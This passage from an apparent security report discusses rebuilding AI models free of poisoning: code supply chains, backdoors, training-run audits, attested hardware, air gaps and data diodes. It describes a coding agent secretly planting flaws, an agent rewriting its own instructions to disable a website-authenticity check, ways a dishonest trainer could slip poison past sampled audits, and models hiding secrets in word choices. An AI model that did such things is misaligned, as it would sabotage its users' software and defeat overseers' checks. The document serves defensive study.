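Compromised training code can bypass every check on the data. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined contain about 392 million lines of code, including the packages they depend on. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised component to publish a corrupted release of LiteLLM, a widely used AI package. The release stole passwords and access keys. A builder can reduce this risk by removing every package that the training run doesn't need, compiling the rest from inspected source, and checking the compiler with Wheeler's method.

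AI models now write much of this code. Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. They also describe a fictional scenario in which a company discovers that its coding agent has been planting subtle flaws for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so everyone affected has to rewrite years of software. A builder replacing a suspect coding model would face a smaller version of this problem. A record of which model wrote each change would limit the work. Without one, the builder may have to go back to the last version from before anyone used the model.

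Replacing the model may not be enough, because a coding agent also includes instructions and tools outside the weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) updates Thompson's attack by testing agents that attempt a set of tasks and then rewrite their own instructions and tools to improve. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that an agent could pass only by turning off the check that a website is genuine. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions accordingly and then often turned off the check in ordinary tasks too, even though the model's weights never changed.

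This contamination often persisted after further rounds on clean tasks. The attack was less reliable than Thompson's, since many planted flaws did not spread, and one agent was vulnerable only after the researchers changed its internal instructions. A rebuild should still discard any instructions and tools that a suspect agent wrote for itself, even if the new agent runs on a new model.

### Where to start training

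A builder who starts from random weights doesn't have to trust any earlier model's weights. When a backdoor's origin is unknown, no other starting point rules out inheriting it through the weights. The builder still has to trust the machines, the people running them, and the inspection of the text and code.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint can take much less compute than retraining from scratch. Suppose a developer learns that a vendor's data was poisoned and that it was first used at step 2 million of 2.5 million. The developer can go back to a checkpoint saved just before that step and repeat only the last fifth of the run, without the vendor's data. The developer then has to trust all the data used before the checkpoint, the evidence that the poisoned data was used only after it, and the storage that held the checkpoint.

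Restarting from an earlier checkpoint saves almost no work if the poisoned documents are scattered through the corpus. With 250 of them at random positions, the first one appears on average 1/251 of the way through the run, or at about step 10,000, so restarting from the last clean checkpoint would save the developer only 0.4 percent of the work.

A builder who worries mainly about the synthetic text in Olmo 3's midtraining could start from the checkpoint published at the end of pretraining and redo only the later stages. Those stages took the Olmo team about 11.5 of the 56 days they needed for the 32-billion-weight model. The builder would have to replace the synthetic examples in all of the later stages, and would still be relying on the tokeniser, the filters and the published checkpoint. *SwaFlow* (2026), from a group outside the Olmo team, makes such choices easier to check by publishing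 the order of its training data along with 386 saved training states. Anyone can look up which documents a model had been trained on by a given state and resume training from there.

The cheapest course is to continue training from a model's final published weights. Xu and colleagues did this with their own earlier models, whose training they knew, training the one with 8 billion weights on 4 trillion more tokens and adding images and sound. Someone who starts from another developer's weights has to trust that developer's corpus, staff and machines, and further training on clean text may leave a backdoor in place. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model made by merging several others inherits from all of them, so averaging a suspect model with a clean one wouldn't produce a clean rebuild. Loading the model file can also be dangerous. In 2024, researchers found about 100 models on Hugging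 Face that ran malicious code when loaded.

If the developer has also published the corpus, a builder can inspect it before deciding whether to use the weights. If the inspection finds nothing, the builder avoids a training run but must trust that the weights were trained only on that corpus. If it finds poison, the builder has to retrain.

### What published projects have managed

Several teams have published enough for others to repeat most of their work. Ettinger and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 5.9 trillion tokens. They released the text, the programs that processed it, the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints. The Swiss Apertus project trained its first models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, from scratch on 15 trillion tokens and released their weights, code and intermediate checkpoints.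 It also lists the exact version of every dataset behind Apertus 1.5, and anyone can download them all. Stanford's Marin project has released models with 8 and 32 billion weights, along with their data.

The Common Pile is a narrower effort that collects 8 terabytes of text in the public domain or under an open licence. The two Comma models, with 7 billion weights each, were trained on this text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Choosing text by licence doesn't keep attackers out, because the collection includes wikis and public code that strangers can edit or add to.

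*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives exact token counts for every source of its model, Soofi S, and notes that developers of "open" models often withhold the data mixture, the filters, the training order and the list of rejected sources. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, 2.8 billion of them active for each token, trained entirely on AMD's chips, so a builder could use hardware other than the Nvidia chips the Olmo team used. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five much smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with their training code and checkpoints.

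SwaFlow comes the closest of these to rebuilding a model from another organisation's inputs. Its team trained a different kind of language model on the published Olmo 3 corpus and can regenerate the data behind any training step. This shows that a well-documented corpus can be used outside the organisation that made it.

Ettinger and colleagues compared base models, which are not yet trained to be assistants, on groups of standard tests. The scores below are averages out of 100. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 have published weights but unpublished corpora.

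| Base model | Mathematics | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin, 32 billion | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |

After further training, the best Olmo model performed close to Qwen 3, a newer model of the same size. It scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) but lower on a test of graduate-level science (57.5 against 67.3). According to Ettinger and colleagues, it was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3.

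These comparisons overstate how competitive a rebuilt model would be, because the rival models date from 2025 or earlier and were not the strongest commercial systems even then. Developers have greatly improved the leading models since. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues still wrote that fully open models trail models that publish only their weights, and that the most capable models are available only through their owners' services. An agency that rebuilt a model from one of these recipes today would get a useful assistant, but one far less capable than the commercial models it could buy.

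Publishing a corpus also doesn't mean anyone has inspected it for poison. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, some planted comments got through the Olmo 3 filters. The Apertus team took nearly all its text from datasets that other groups had prepared. The team's checks cover licences, origins, website owners' objections, personal information and toxic language, and none of these would catch a politely worded falsehood.

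The Apertus team does have a defence against the other danger, leaked secrets. Its training program leaves out a random selection of tokens when it measures the model's errors, so the model doesn't learn to predict every token of a passage. This makes it harder to extract the passage word for word. A rebuild could use this method to limit the harm from a password that the scanners missed.

None of these projects was a clean rebuild, because the teams did not work inside a trust boundary, inspect every input for tampering or set out to replace a suspect model. The public evidence that a clean rebuild is possible is therefore indirect. It shows that organisations can assemble the inputs and train from scratch, but not how well inspection would work at that scale.

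### Training costs less than reading

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For a model with 30 billion weights and the reference corpus, that comes to

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. A GPU, the kind of chip used for training, that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} = 1.25 \text{ million hours}.$$

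The run would take 51 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $2.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use.

The Olmo 3 run suggests this estimate is slightly optimistic. Its main pretraining stage used about 980,000 GPU-hours for 5.5 trillion tokens, including time lost to crashes. At that rate, the rebuild would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the training that turns the model into an assistant. A builder who follows a published recipe can avoid many experiments.

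The table compares the cost of the $2.5 million run with the cost of review. The assumed wages and reading speeds are $30 an hour and three minutes per document for a person reading documents, and $100 an hour and 400 lines an hour for an engineer reviewing code. For review by a model, the assumptions are two operations per weight for each token, 10 tokens per line of code, and the same GPU speed and price as for training.

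| Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 30 billion weights | $2.5 million |
| Have a model with 3 billion weights read the corpus | $83,000 |
| Have a model with 30 billion weights read the corpus | $830,000 |
| Have people check the 0.1 percent of documents that a filter flags | $15 million |
| Have people read the whole corpus | $15 billion |
| Have a model with 500 billion weights read 392 million lines of code | $5,400 |
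| Have engineers read the same code | $98 million |

People's time is by far the largest cost. The $2.5 million that pays for training would pay people to read about 1.7 million documents, or 0.017 percent of the corpus. If a filter flagged more than that, checking the flagged documents would cost more than training. Two filters that Draganov and colleagues tested flagged far more than that on clean data. A builder would therefore have to delete most flagged documents unread and save people's time for random samples, preference data and the code that handles training data.

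A builder can afford to have a model read the data, but must then trust that model as another filter. Following Wheeler's reasoning about compilers, the builder could use two models from unrelated developers and remove whatever either one flags. An attacker who relies on a corrupted reader to let text through would then need to have corrupted both. Two readers with 3 billion weights each would cost about $170,000, or 7 percent of the cost of the training run. Together they would remove more clean text than either would alone, and well-disguised poison could still get past both.

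Inspection costs depend on the size of the corpus, while training costs also grow with the size of the model. Training a model with 500 billion weights on the same text would cost about $42 million, but inspecting the text would cost no more than before. A builder can also reuse an inspected corpus for other models, paying again only to inspect new material or to apply a better filter to old material.

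## How can anyone check that the weights came from the inspected inputs?

An agency that has inspected a corpus also needs to know that its new model was trained on that corpus and nothing else. A signed manifest and a signed model file can't establish this, because both signatures would still be valid if an engineer slipped 250 extra documents into the training run. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that even publishing the data and code isn't enough, because nothing ties a particular set of weights to them.

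The obvious test, training again from the same inputs and comparing the weights, fails with ordinary software because two honest runs produce different weights.

### Why two honest runs differ

Training programs round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding a millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives zero, because rounding removes the millionth. Subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding the millionth gives the right answer, a millionth.

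A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which finishes first. Using more GPUs also changes how the software divides the sums. Some programs time several versions of a calculation and pick the fastest, so a software update or a different timing result can change the order on the same machine.

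*OPEN-1B* describes further discrepancies that arise from using different chips. When computing $a \times b + c$, one chip may round once and another twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different chips.

These differences begin in the last digits but can grow, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites evidence that two runs with the same settings can end at "meaningfully different models". Number formats with fewer bits make the problem worse. In *CertiSum* (2026), Rhyner, Gao and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, and 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

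### What exact repetition takes, and what it costs

Bitwise repeatable training gives the same weights every time, down to the last bit. Builders usually achieve this by fixing the order of every sum, both within each GPU and between GPUs. To get the same result on different chips, they must also impose one rounding rule and compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

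The data must also arrive in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. The OPEN-1B team numbered all the windows of text in one sequence and assigned window $m$ to GPU number $m \bmod R$, where $R$ is the number of GPUs. Adding GPUs changes which GPU reads a window but not which training step uses it.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid fixing the order of additions, because a sum that isn't rounded until the end is the same in any order. They found that ordinary 32-bit addition could hold the exact sum for 99.2 percent of the matrix results they examined in 4-bit training. Their software uses a quick check to identify many of these exact results, and recomputes the rest with exact arithmetic. In some parts of training, where the check rarely succeeds, the software uses exact arithmetic from the start.

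The cost depends mostly on how different the machines can be.

| Where the run repeats exactly | Test | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same type and number of chips | Llama model with 7 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 1.6 to 8.2% |
| AMD and Nvidia chips, with different ways of dividing the work | Models with 8 to 14 billion weights, timed on AMD chips | 11.8 to 77.3% |
| Nvidia and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | OPEN-1B, 1.6 billion weights | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

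The figures for matching chips come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Much of the slowdown comes from attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others. Qiang and colleagues report that fixing the order of sums slows one attention calculation by up to 37.9 percent, and that better scheduling makes the repeatable version up to 1.28 times faster. The slowdown can be greater if the builder splits individual layers across GPUs, because the repeatable settings then cut communication speed between them by 64 to 89 percent.

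A slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent would add between $40,000 and $205,000 to the cost of the $2.5 million training run estimated earlier. A fivefold slowdown would raise the total to $12.5 million. The OPEN-1B team also used 8-bit numbers because exact 16-bit arithmetic was even slower, and the finished model predicted text somewhat worse than an ordinary 16-bit version.

Rhyner and colleagues' method looks like the best compromise, but the evidence for it is limited. They showed identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips for only 200 steps, while training on the reference corpus would take 2.5 million. Developers have their own reason to make training repeatable on matching chips, because it makes faults much easier to trace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training software that is repeatable from end to end, with minimal slowdown.

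### Replaying part of the run

An auditor who can't afford to repeat a whole training run can still repeat parts of it. Researchers first proposed this in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to enforcing rules on large training runs. During training, the system would log snapshots of the weights. The developer would later have to produce a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints that led to each snapshot, and the auditor would rerun chosen segments of the training. Shavit noted that other researchers had already found ways to fool the 2021 scheme.

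Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this into a protocol called proof of training data:

1. Before training, the trainer hashes every document, then hashes all those results together with a random number. The final hash is the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the documents.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
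3. After training, the trainer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The seed matters because a dishonest trainer could otherwise choose starting weights close to those of a poisoned model, or invent documents that push the weights towards it. Under the protocol, changing one character of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the whole corpus.

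Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) later tightened the procedure in *ReplayAudit*, which covers fine-tuning by an outside contractor. They explain that a checkpoint must contain the weights, the running averages that the training program keeps, the state of its random number generator and its position in the data. The trainer must seal these records before the auditor picks which segments to check, or a dishonest trainer could behave well only in those segments. Their prototype caught a false record in the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights. In separate tests, they reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

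If training isn't exactly repeatable, the auditor has to allow some difference. Choi and colleagues compare the auditor's result $\hat{W}_i$ with the reported checkpoint $W_i$, relative to how far each has moved from the previous checkpoint $W_{i-1}$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the size of a difference and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) also sets a tolerance from experiments, but it compares gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. A loose tolerance lets a dishonest trainer hide small changes, but a tight one leads the auditor to accuse honest trainers. If training can be repeated exactly, the auditor can just compare two hashes.

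### Why a small addition is hard to catch

Suppose a run has $N$ segments, a dishonest trainer altered $k$ of them, and the auditor replays $s$ at random. The chance of replaying at least one altered segment is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \bigg/ \binom{N}{s}.$$

If the trainer altered 10 of 1,000 segments, an auditor who replays 50 random segments has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one altered segment. If the trainer altered only one, the chance is 5 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to replay 258 segments in the first case and 950 in the second.

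A run on the reference corpus can be divided into 1,000 segments of 2,500 steps each. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, they fall in about 220 segments, so an auditor who replays 50 will almost certainly include an affected one. But that segment will usually contain only one or two poisoned documents among 10 million clean ones, and their effect on the weights may be smaller than the tolerance. If the replay repeated the training exactly, the auditor would see the mismatch.

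A trainer who expects an exact comparison would do better to put all the poisoned documents in one training step. At the average length that Souly and colleagues used, 250 documents take up about a tenth of a batch of 4 million tokens, so they would fit. Replaying 50 segments would then find them only 5 percent of the time. This might weaken the backdoor, since Souly and colleagues placed their documents at random positions throughout training, but the trainer could choose a late step to give the model less time to forget them.

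Choi and colleagues tested larger additions on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They added to one of 18 segments either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more data as computer code. The weights moved noticeably further than usual in that segment, so the auditor could identify it and confirm the addition by retraining it. They acknowledge that a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection, and that their protocol can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

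Several methods try to improve on randomly sampling segments. Xia and colleagues check steps more often when the reported error or the size of the weight change looks unusual. In their tests, the suspicious group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 where the trainer had skipped an update. The method cut auditing time by 49 and 67 percent in two learning-rate tests but increased it by 38 percent in a test with skipped updates. The savings are optimistic because the team used its knowledge of the alterations to decide how many steps to check. The trainer also writes the reports that guide the search, so a dishonest one could make them look ordinary.

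Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that records hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update. A change made between two updates breaks the chain of fingerprints. To catch a change made within an update, the system repeats a random 1 percent of updates during training. Training with this system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training for a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs. The system caught data insertions almost every time in tests at the scale of known poisoning attacks, but those tests spread the insertions evenly through training. A 1 percent check has about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of 250 altered updates, but only a 1 percent chance if the trainer alters a single update.

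Auditors who replay training can reliably catch a single altered step only by repeating every step. OPEN-1B is the largest published run designed to be replayed, with 400 billion tokens and 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay any step on one machine, but a single GPU of the kind the team used would need about 3.7 years for the whole run, assuming it worked as fast as each of the original 48. The team proposes dividing the steps among many independent auditors, who would together have to cover all of them.

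Training costs little compared with human inspection, so an agency could afford a full replay more easily than this suggests. If training were exactly repeatable across different makes of chip, two teams could train from the same inputs on different hardware and compare hashes of the final weights. This would restore the exact match that Wheeler's test for compilers relies on. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a full pretraining run of a large model.

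Even a perfect match would not prove that the software was trustworthy. If the training program inserts text, it will do so again in the replay, so the auditor also has to inspect the code. The OPEN-1B team released its training code, but the library that performs the arithmetic is proprietary, so auditors have to rely on the company that trained the model.

The auditor must also see the data and weights, which a commercial developer may refuse to hand over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running the replay in a data centre that both sides trust. It also considers having the chips save signed snapshots of their memory, which would make a false transcript harder to construct. It estimates that this is one to five years away.

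### Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Attested hardware produces a signed statement about what a machine did, so nobody has to repeat the work. Aguirre and Millet's demonstration uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. As the machine starts, the chip records hashes of the machine's basic software. A certificate then links the training code and data to the resulting weights. Someone with a copy of the data can check that its hash matches the one in the certificate.

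The certificate could expose data that the trainer did not declare, provided the recorded software actually prevents any other data from entering. Aguirre and Millet go too far when they say a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, because they also say the project doesn't address detecting poisoned data. In July 2024 the system covered only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it.

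Users of attested hardware have to trust the companies that make and run it. An agency that already buys its chips from those companies may accept this, but rival governments probably would not. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a few vendors control the necessary designs and estimate that chips built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a trainer could prove that every update from the starting weights to the final ones followed the agreed rules and used the agreed corpus. The auditor would not need to see the corpus, trust the trainer's machines or repeat any of the training.

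Nobody has come close to proving a large pretraining run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights. Even if pretraining steps were that easy to prove, proving the 2.5 million steps for the reference corpus one after another would take about 20 years. The same paper cites an estimate that proving a training run costs roughly 500,000 times as much as the training, so proving a $2.5 million run would cost about $1.25 trillion. Existing systems also prove a simplified version of the arithmetic, so they don't show exactly what the GPU computed.

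Their own design would add only about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results, an independent device would record the traffic between machines, and the auditor would demand proofs of randomly chosen calculations. They think a working prototype is possible in about three years, but 13 research and engineering problems remain. The auditor could still miss a single altered step because it would check only a sample of the calculations.

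*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs much less computation because it proves only how well the finished model predicts certain texts, not how the model was trained. For a model with 13 billion weights, the calculations it covers take 131 seconds to prove. A buyer could use such a proof to confirm a claim about performance, but a poisoned model could have the same score.

| Method | What it can show | Whom or what one must trust | Largest demonstration | Overhead |
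|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (OPEN-1B) | The replayed steps used the declared data and code | The arithmetic library and the auditors | Pretraining on 400 billion tokens, 1.6 billion weights | About 5 times the cost of ordinary training, plus the replay |
| Fingerprints with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | The weights form an unbroken chain, and the sampled updates are correct | A protected program on the trainer's own machine | Timing tests with 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time |
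| Attested hardware (Aguirre and Millet) | The recorded software turned these inputs into these weights | Chip maker, cloud operator and recorded software | Fine-tuning demonstration | Not reported |
| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA) | A fine-tuning step followed the rules in simplified arithmetic | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | One step, 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds for that step |

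For a clean rebuild, replay is the most practical of these methods, because the agency already owns the data and can give its auditors access to everything. Zero-knowledge proofs solve a secrecy problem that the agency mostly doesn't have. Attested hardware could add a useful record of what each machine ran. Liu and Sharma's protected program is easy to add to a run, but it assumes that a trainer with full control of the machine can't alter or imitate the program. That is a strong assumption if the trainer could be a hostile state or a skilled insider.

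Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, are harder to check. Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning because the model generates its training data as it goes, so the trainer can't commit to the data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design doesn't cover reinforcement learning yet either, although the later stages are easier to poison.

### Asking the model what it has read

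A membership test tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they have read better than similar text they haven't. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document $d$ as

$$M(d, \theta) = \bar{L}(\theta, V) - L(\theta, d),$$

where $L(\theta, d)$ is the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on the document, and $\bar{L}(\theta, V)$ is its average error on a set of texts $V$ kept out of training. A high value suggests that the model has read the document.

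The test works best on a series of checkpoints. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the effect was strongest right after the model was trained on a segment and then faded. By testing 1 percent of the declared data against nearby checkpoints, they could catch a trainer who had invented checkpoints or skipped part of the data. All their new tests together took about 1.3 percent as much computation as training.

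The evidence is much weaker when only the finished model is available. A document used once, early in training, may leave no measurable trace, so a low score doesn't show that it was absent. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model can predict a text well if it was trained on near-copies or if the text is easy to predict. If the pump manufacturer's instructions appear on a dozen other sites, the test can't show which copy the model was trained on.

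The main limitation of even a perfect membership test is that auditors can test only the texts they have, which don't include an attacker's extra documents. As Liu and Sharma point out, evidence that a model has learned the declared data doesn't rule out undeclared poison. The model could pass the test on all 10 billion documents in the reference corpus and still have learned a backdoor from 250 others.

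Membership tests are more useful for checking that a contractor didn't leave something out. The agency could put distinctive sentences in the corpus before handing it over, then test whether the model had learned them. *OVIG* describes several methods that embed such signals in training data, but notes that a trainer could preserve the signals while skipping work or making small, targeted changes.

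### An exact record of poisoned training

If an agency could prove that a model's weights came only from the recorded inputs, and the model later misbehaved, investigators could limit their search to the recorded data, the code and the machines.

The proof would not show that any of those inputs were harmless. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to using. An exact audit can establish which of the 332 million documents in the OPEN-1B mix the model was trained on, but not what the model learned from them, a problem that filters and data attribution have not solved. *OPEN-1B* acknowledges that such an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but it overstates what the audit can do when it says an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". If inspectors had missed 250 well-written poisoned documents, an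 honest trainer would train on them as instructed, and every hash in the replay would match.

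## What does an air gap add, and how do inputs cross it?

A careful builder also plans for inspection having missed something, and an air gap is useful for that. It separates a flawed model from the person who planted the flaw, though it doesn't make the corpus any cleaner.

Without a network connection, an outsider can't log in to copy the weights or send the model the phrase that triggers a backdoor. Agents like the ones Hu and colleagues trained, which try to fetch an attacker's program, get no reply. The supplier also can't replace the model without notice. It stays the same until someone brings in a new version, so test results from March still apply in June.

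Even with an air gap, poison can arrive inside data that the builder has inspected and approved, and a backdoor triggered by something that occurs naturally, such as a file path, needs no message from outside. Employees can still steal files, and the model's output can reveal information to one employee that only another is allowed to know. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints a list of attack routes from RAND, an American research institute, several of which work against disconnected computers. Attackers can plant a portable device, bribe or blackmail an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off.

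A network used for training can't be completely isolated, because a corpus, software and chips have to go in and results have to come out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), which covers the equipment that connects networks of different sensitivity, describes an attack in which someone on the less trusted side sends in malicious software that then leaks data along the return path. A poisoned corpus might leak data in the same way if it taught a model to hide secrets in its answers, though no published experiment appears to have achieved this by poisoning pretraining data.

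### Moving a dataset inside

Suppose an agency wants to bring in the reference corpus. A team with ordinary internet access collects the pages, packs them into 10,000 shards and signs a manifest. It then copies the shards to a staging system that has no link to the internal network, and quarantines them there.

Official guidance now recommends this step. Australia drew up the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from six other countries, including the NSA. A list of changes published under the same title in 2026 shows that the agencies added the section on quarantine and testing that March. They advise builders to keep outside data on dedicated, isolated machines, scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal systems only once it meets a basic level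 of security. They don't explain how to scan for poisoning, which is the hard part. They also state that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but they name no dataset or victim, so readers can't judge how serious the attacks are.

Software scans quarantined data for malware, passwords and whatever poison it can recognise. Australia's rules for government systems, *Data transfers* (2026), require staff to hold anything that fails a check until someone has reviewed it. That is unrealistic for a corpus, because even an accurate filter flags millions of documents. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) allows organisations to review a sample large enough to show whether the detector works. The builder can delete the rest of the flagged documents unread.

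Next the team converts each page to plain text with a few fixed fields, such as address, date and body. A web page or PDF can contain a script or exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, but plain text does nothing by itself. A simple format also makes incoming data easier to check. The Australian Signals Directorate advises blocking everything by default and admitting only data that fits predefined rules. A short program can check that a record has three fields, valid characters and a reasonable length, while checking every feature of a PDF would take a much larger program with more flaws.

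The converter has to open the hostile originals, so it belongs in quarantine, on machines the team can wipe. The converter also changes every file's hash, so the team has to sign a second manifest that links each text to its original page. Conversion doesn't change the wording, so a poisoned comment under the pump instructions remains in the converted text.

The converted shards then cross through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. At 1 gigabit per second, the corpus's 40 terabytes take

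$$\frac{40 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{9}} = 320{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or just under four days. Staff could carry in disks instead, but a disk can also carry data out, so it should never leave again.

Because nothing comes back through a diode, the receiving computers can't request a lost file. A program inside checks the manifest's signature with a public key that staff brought in earlier by another route, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If a shard doesn't match, staff ask the outside team to send it again. This second check catches only damage and tampering that happen in transit.

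Finally, two people approve the import, each with a separate key, before the training system can read the files. They can't read 10 billion documents, so they approve a hash based on the source list, the scan results and a few samples. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise the most sensitive actions but let each organisation decide which actions those are. Importing a corpus should be one of them, because requiring two approvers stops a lone insider from adding 250 documents after the scan. It doesn't help if the scan missed poisoned documents and both approvers trust the results.

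The builder also has to decide how much to clean the data before it crosses the air gap. A single 400-terabyte Common Crawl archive would take 37 days to go through the same diode, so it helps to extract the text first. But an attacker can more easily steal or alter a filter that runs outside the gap. One compromise is to extract and convert the text in quarantine, then run the most sensitive filters inside.

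### Letting results out

If the network holds secrets, exports need stricter control than imports. For SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, the Australian rules require a trusted person or service to review, authorise and digitally sign every export. Staff who carry data out by hand must also check its signatures and protective markings and search the text for keywords. Someone must verify the complete transfer log at least once a month.

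These checks work well against mistakes, such as exporting a file marked SECRET, but are much weaker against a model that hides data on purpose. If a model can choose between two equally natural words once per sentence, each choice conveys one bit, so 10,000 sentences convey 1,250 bytes, enough for dozens of passwords. A reviewer would see only ordinary prose. Border equipment can limit how much leaks this way, but the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that the equipment is unlikely to eliminate such leaks when it handles complex data, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide one message in another.

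A builder can tighten that limit by releasing short results in a fixed format, such as a test score to two decimal places, instead of the model's writing. The weights would be the riskiest export. A model trained on secret documents may have memorised some of them, so the builder should protect its weights at least as strictly as those documents.

### Software packages and starting weights

Software can take the same route, but a package is more dangerous than a document because people import it to run it. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise builders to check signatures, scan for malware, examine each program by analysing its code and running it, and keep a bill of materials. In a 2024 case they describe, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

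The agencies also warn about malicious packages whose names resemble popular ones. A closed network gives some protection, because an engineer who mistypes a name will find only approved packages. For stronger protection, the builder can import only source code, compile it inside the network and allow nothing else to run.

An air gap blocks security fixes as well as silent updates, so operators have to bring each fix across the gap as they do other inputs. Waiting a few weeks before importing a new release gives other users time to discover any malicious code in it, such as the password-stealing code in one LiteLLM release. The wait is risky on ordinary networks, because attackers may exploit known flaws in the old version in the meantime. Operators of a closed network can wait longer, because outsiders can't reach the flawed program directly, though insiders can.

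Starting weights are easy to move but very hard to inspect. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 60 gigabytes and crosses the diode in eight minutes. Some model files can run code when a program loads them, so the agencies recommend formats that hold only weights. The team can convert a file to such a format in quarantine. The agencies also warn of malware hidden in pieces among the weights. They suggest that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning the model can disrupt the malware, though this often makes the model perform somewhat worse.

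These measures protect the agency's computers from the file but do little about a backdoor in the model's weights, because a weight-only format preserves the weights exactly. The agencies also recommend testing each version of a model and keeping a register of the approved ones, which makes it harder for someone to substitute another model later.

Two of their other suggestions are harder to follow than they sound. One is a reproducible build, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can build it and compare checksums. This works only if training produces exactly the same model each time, which it doesn't with ordinary training software. The other is to train several models on different datasets and look for one that behaves differently. This multiplies the cost of training and would probably miss a backdoor.

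### What the SL5 standard requires

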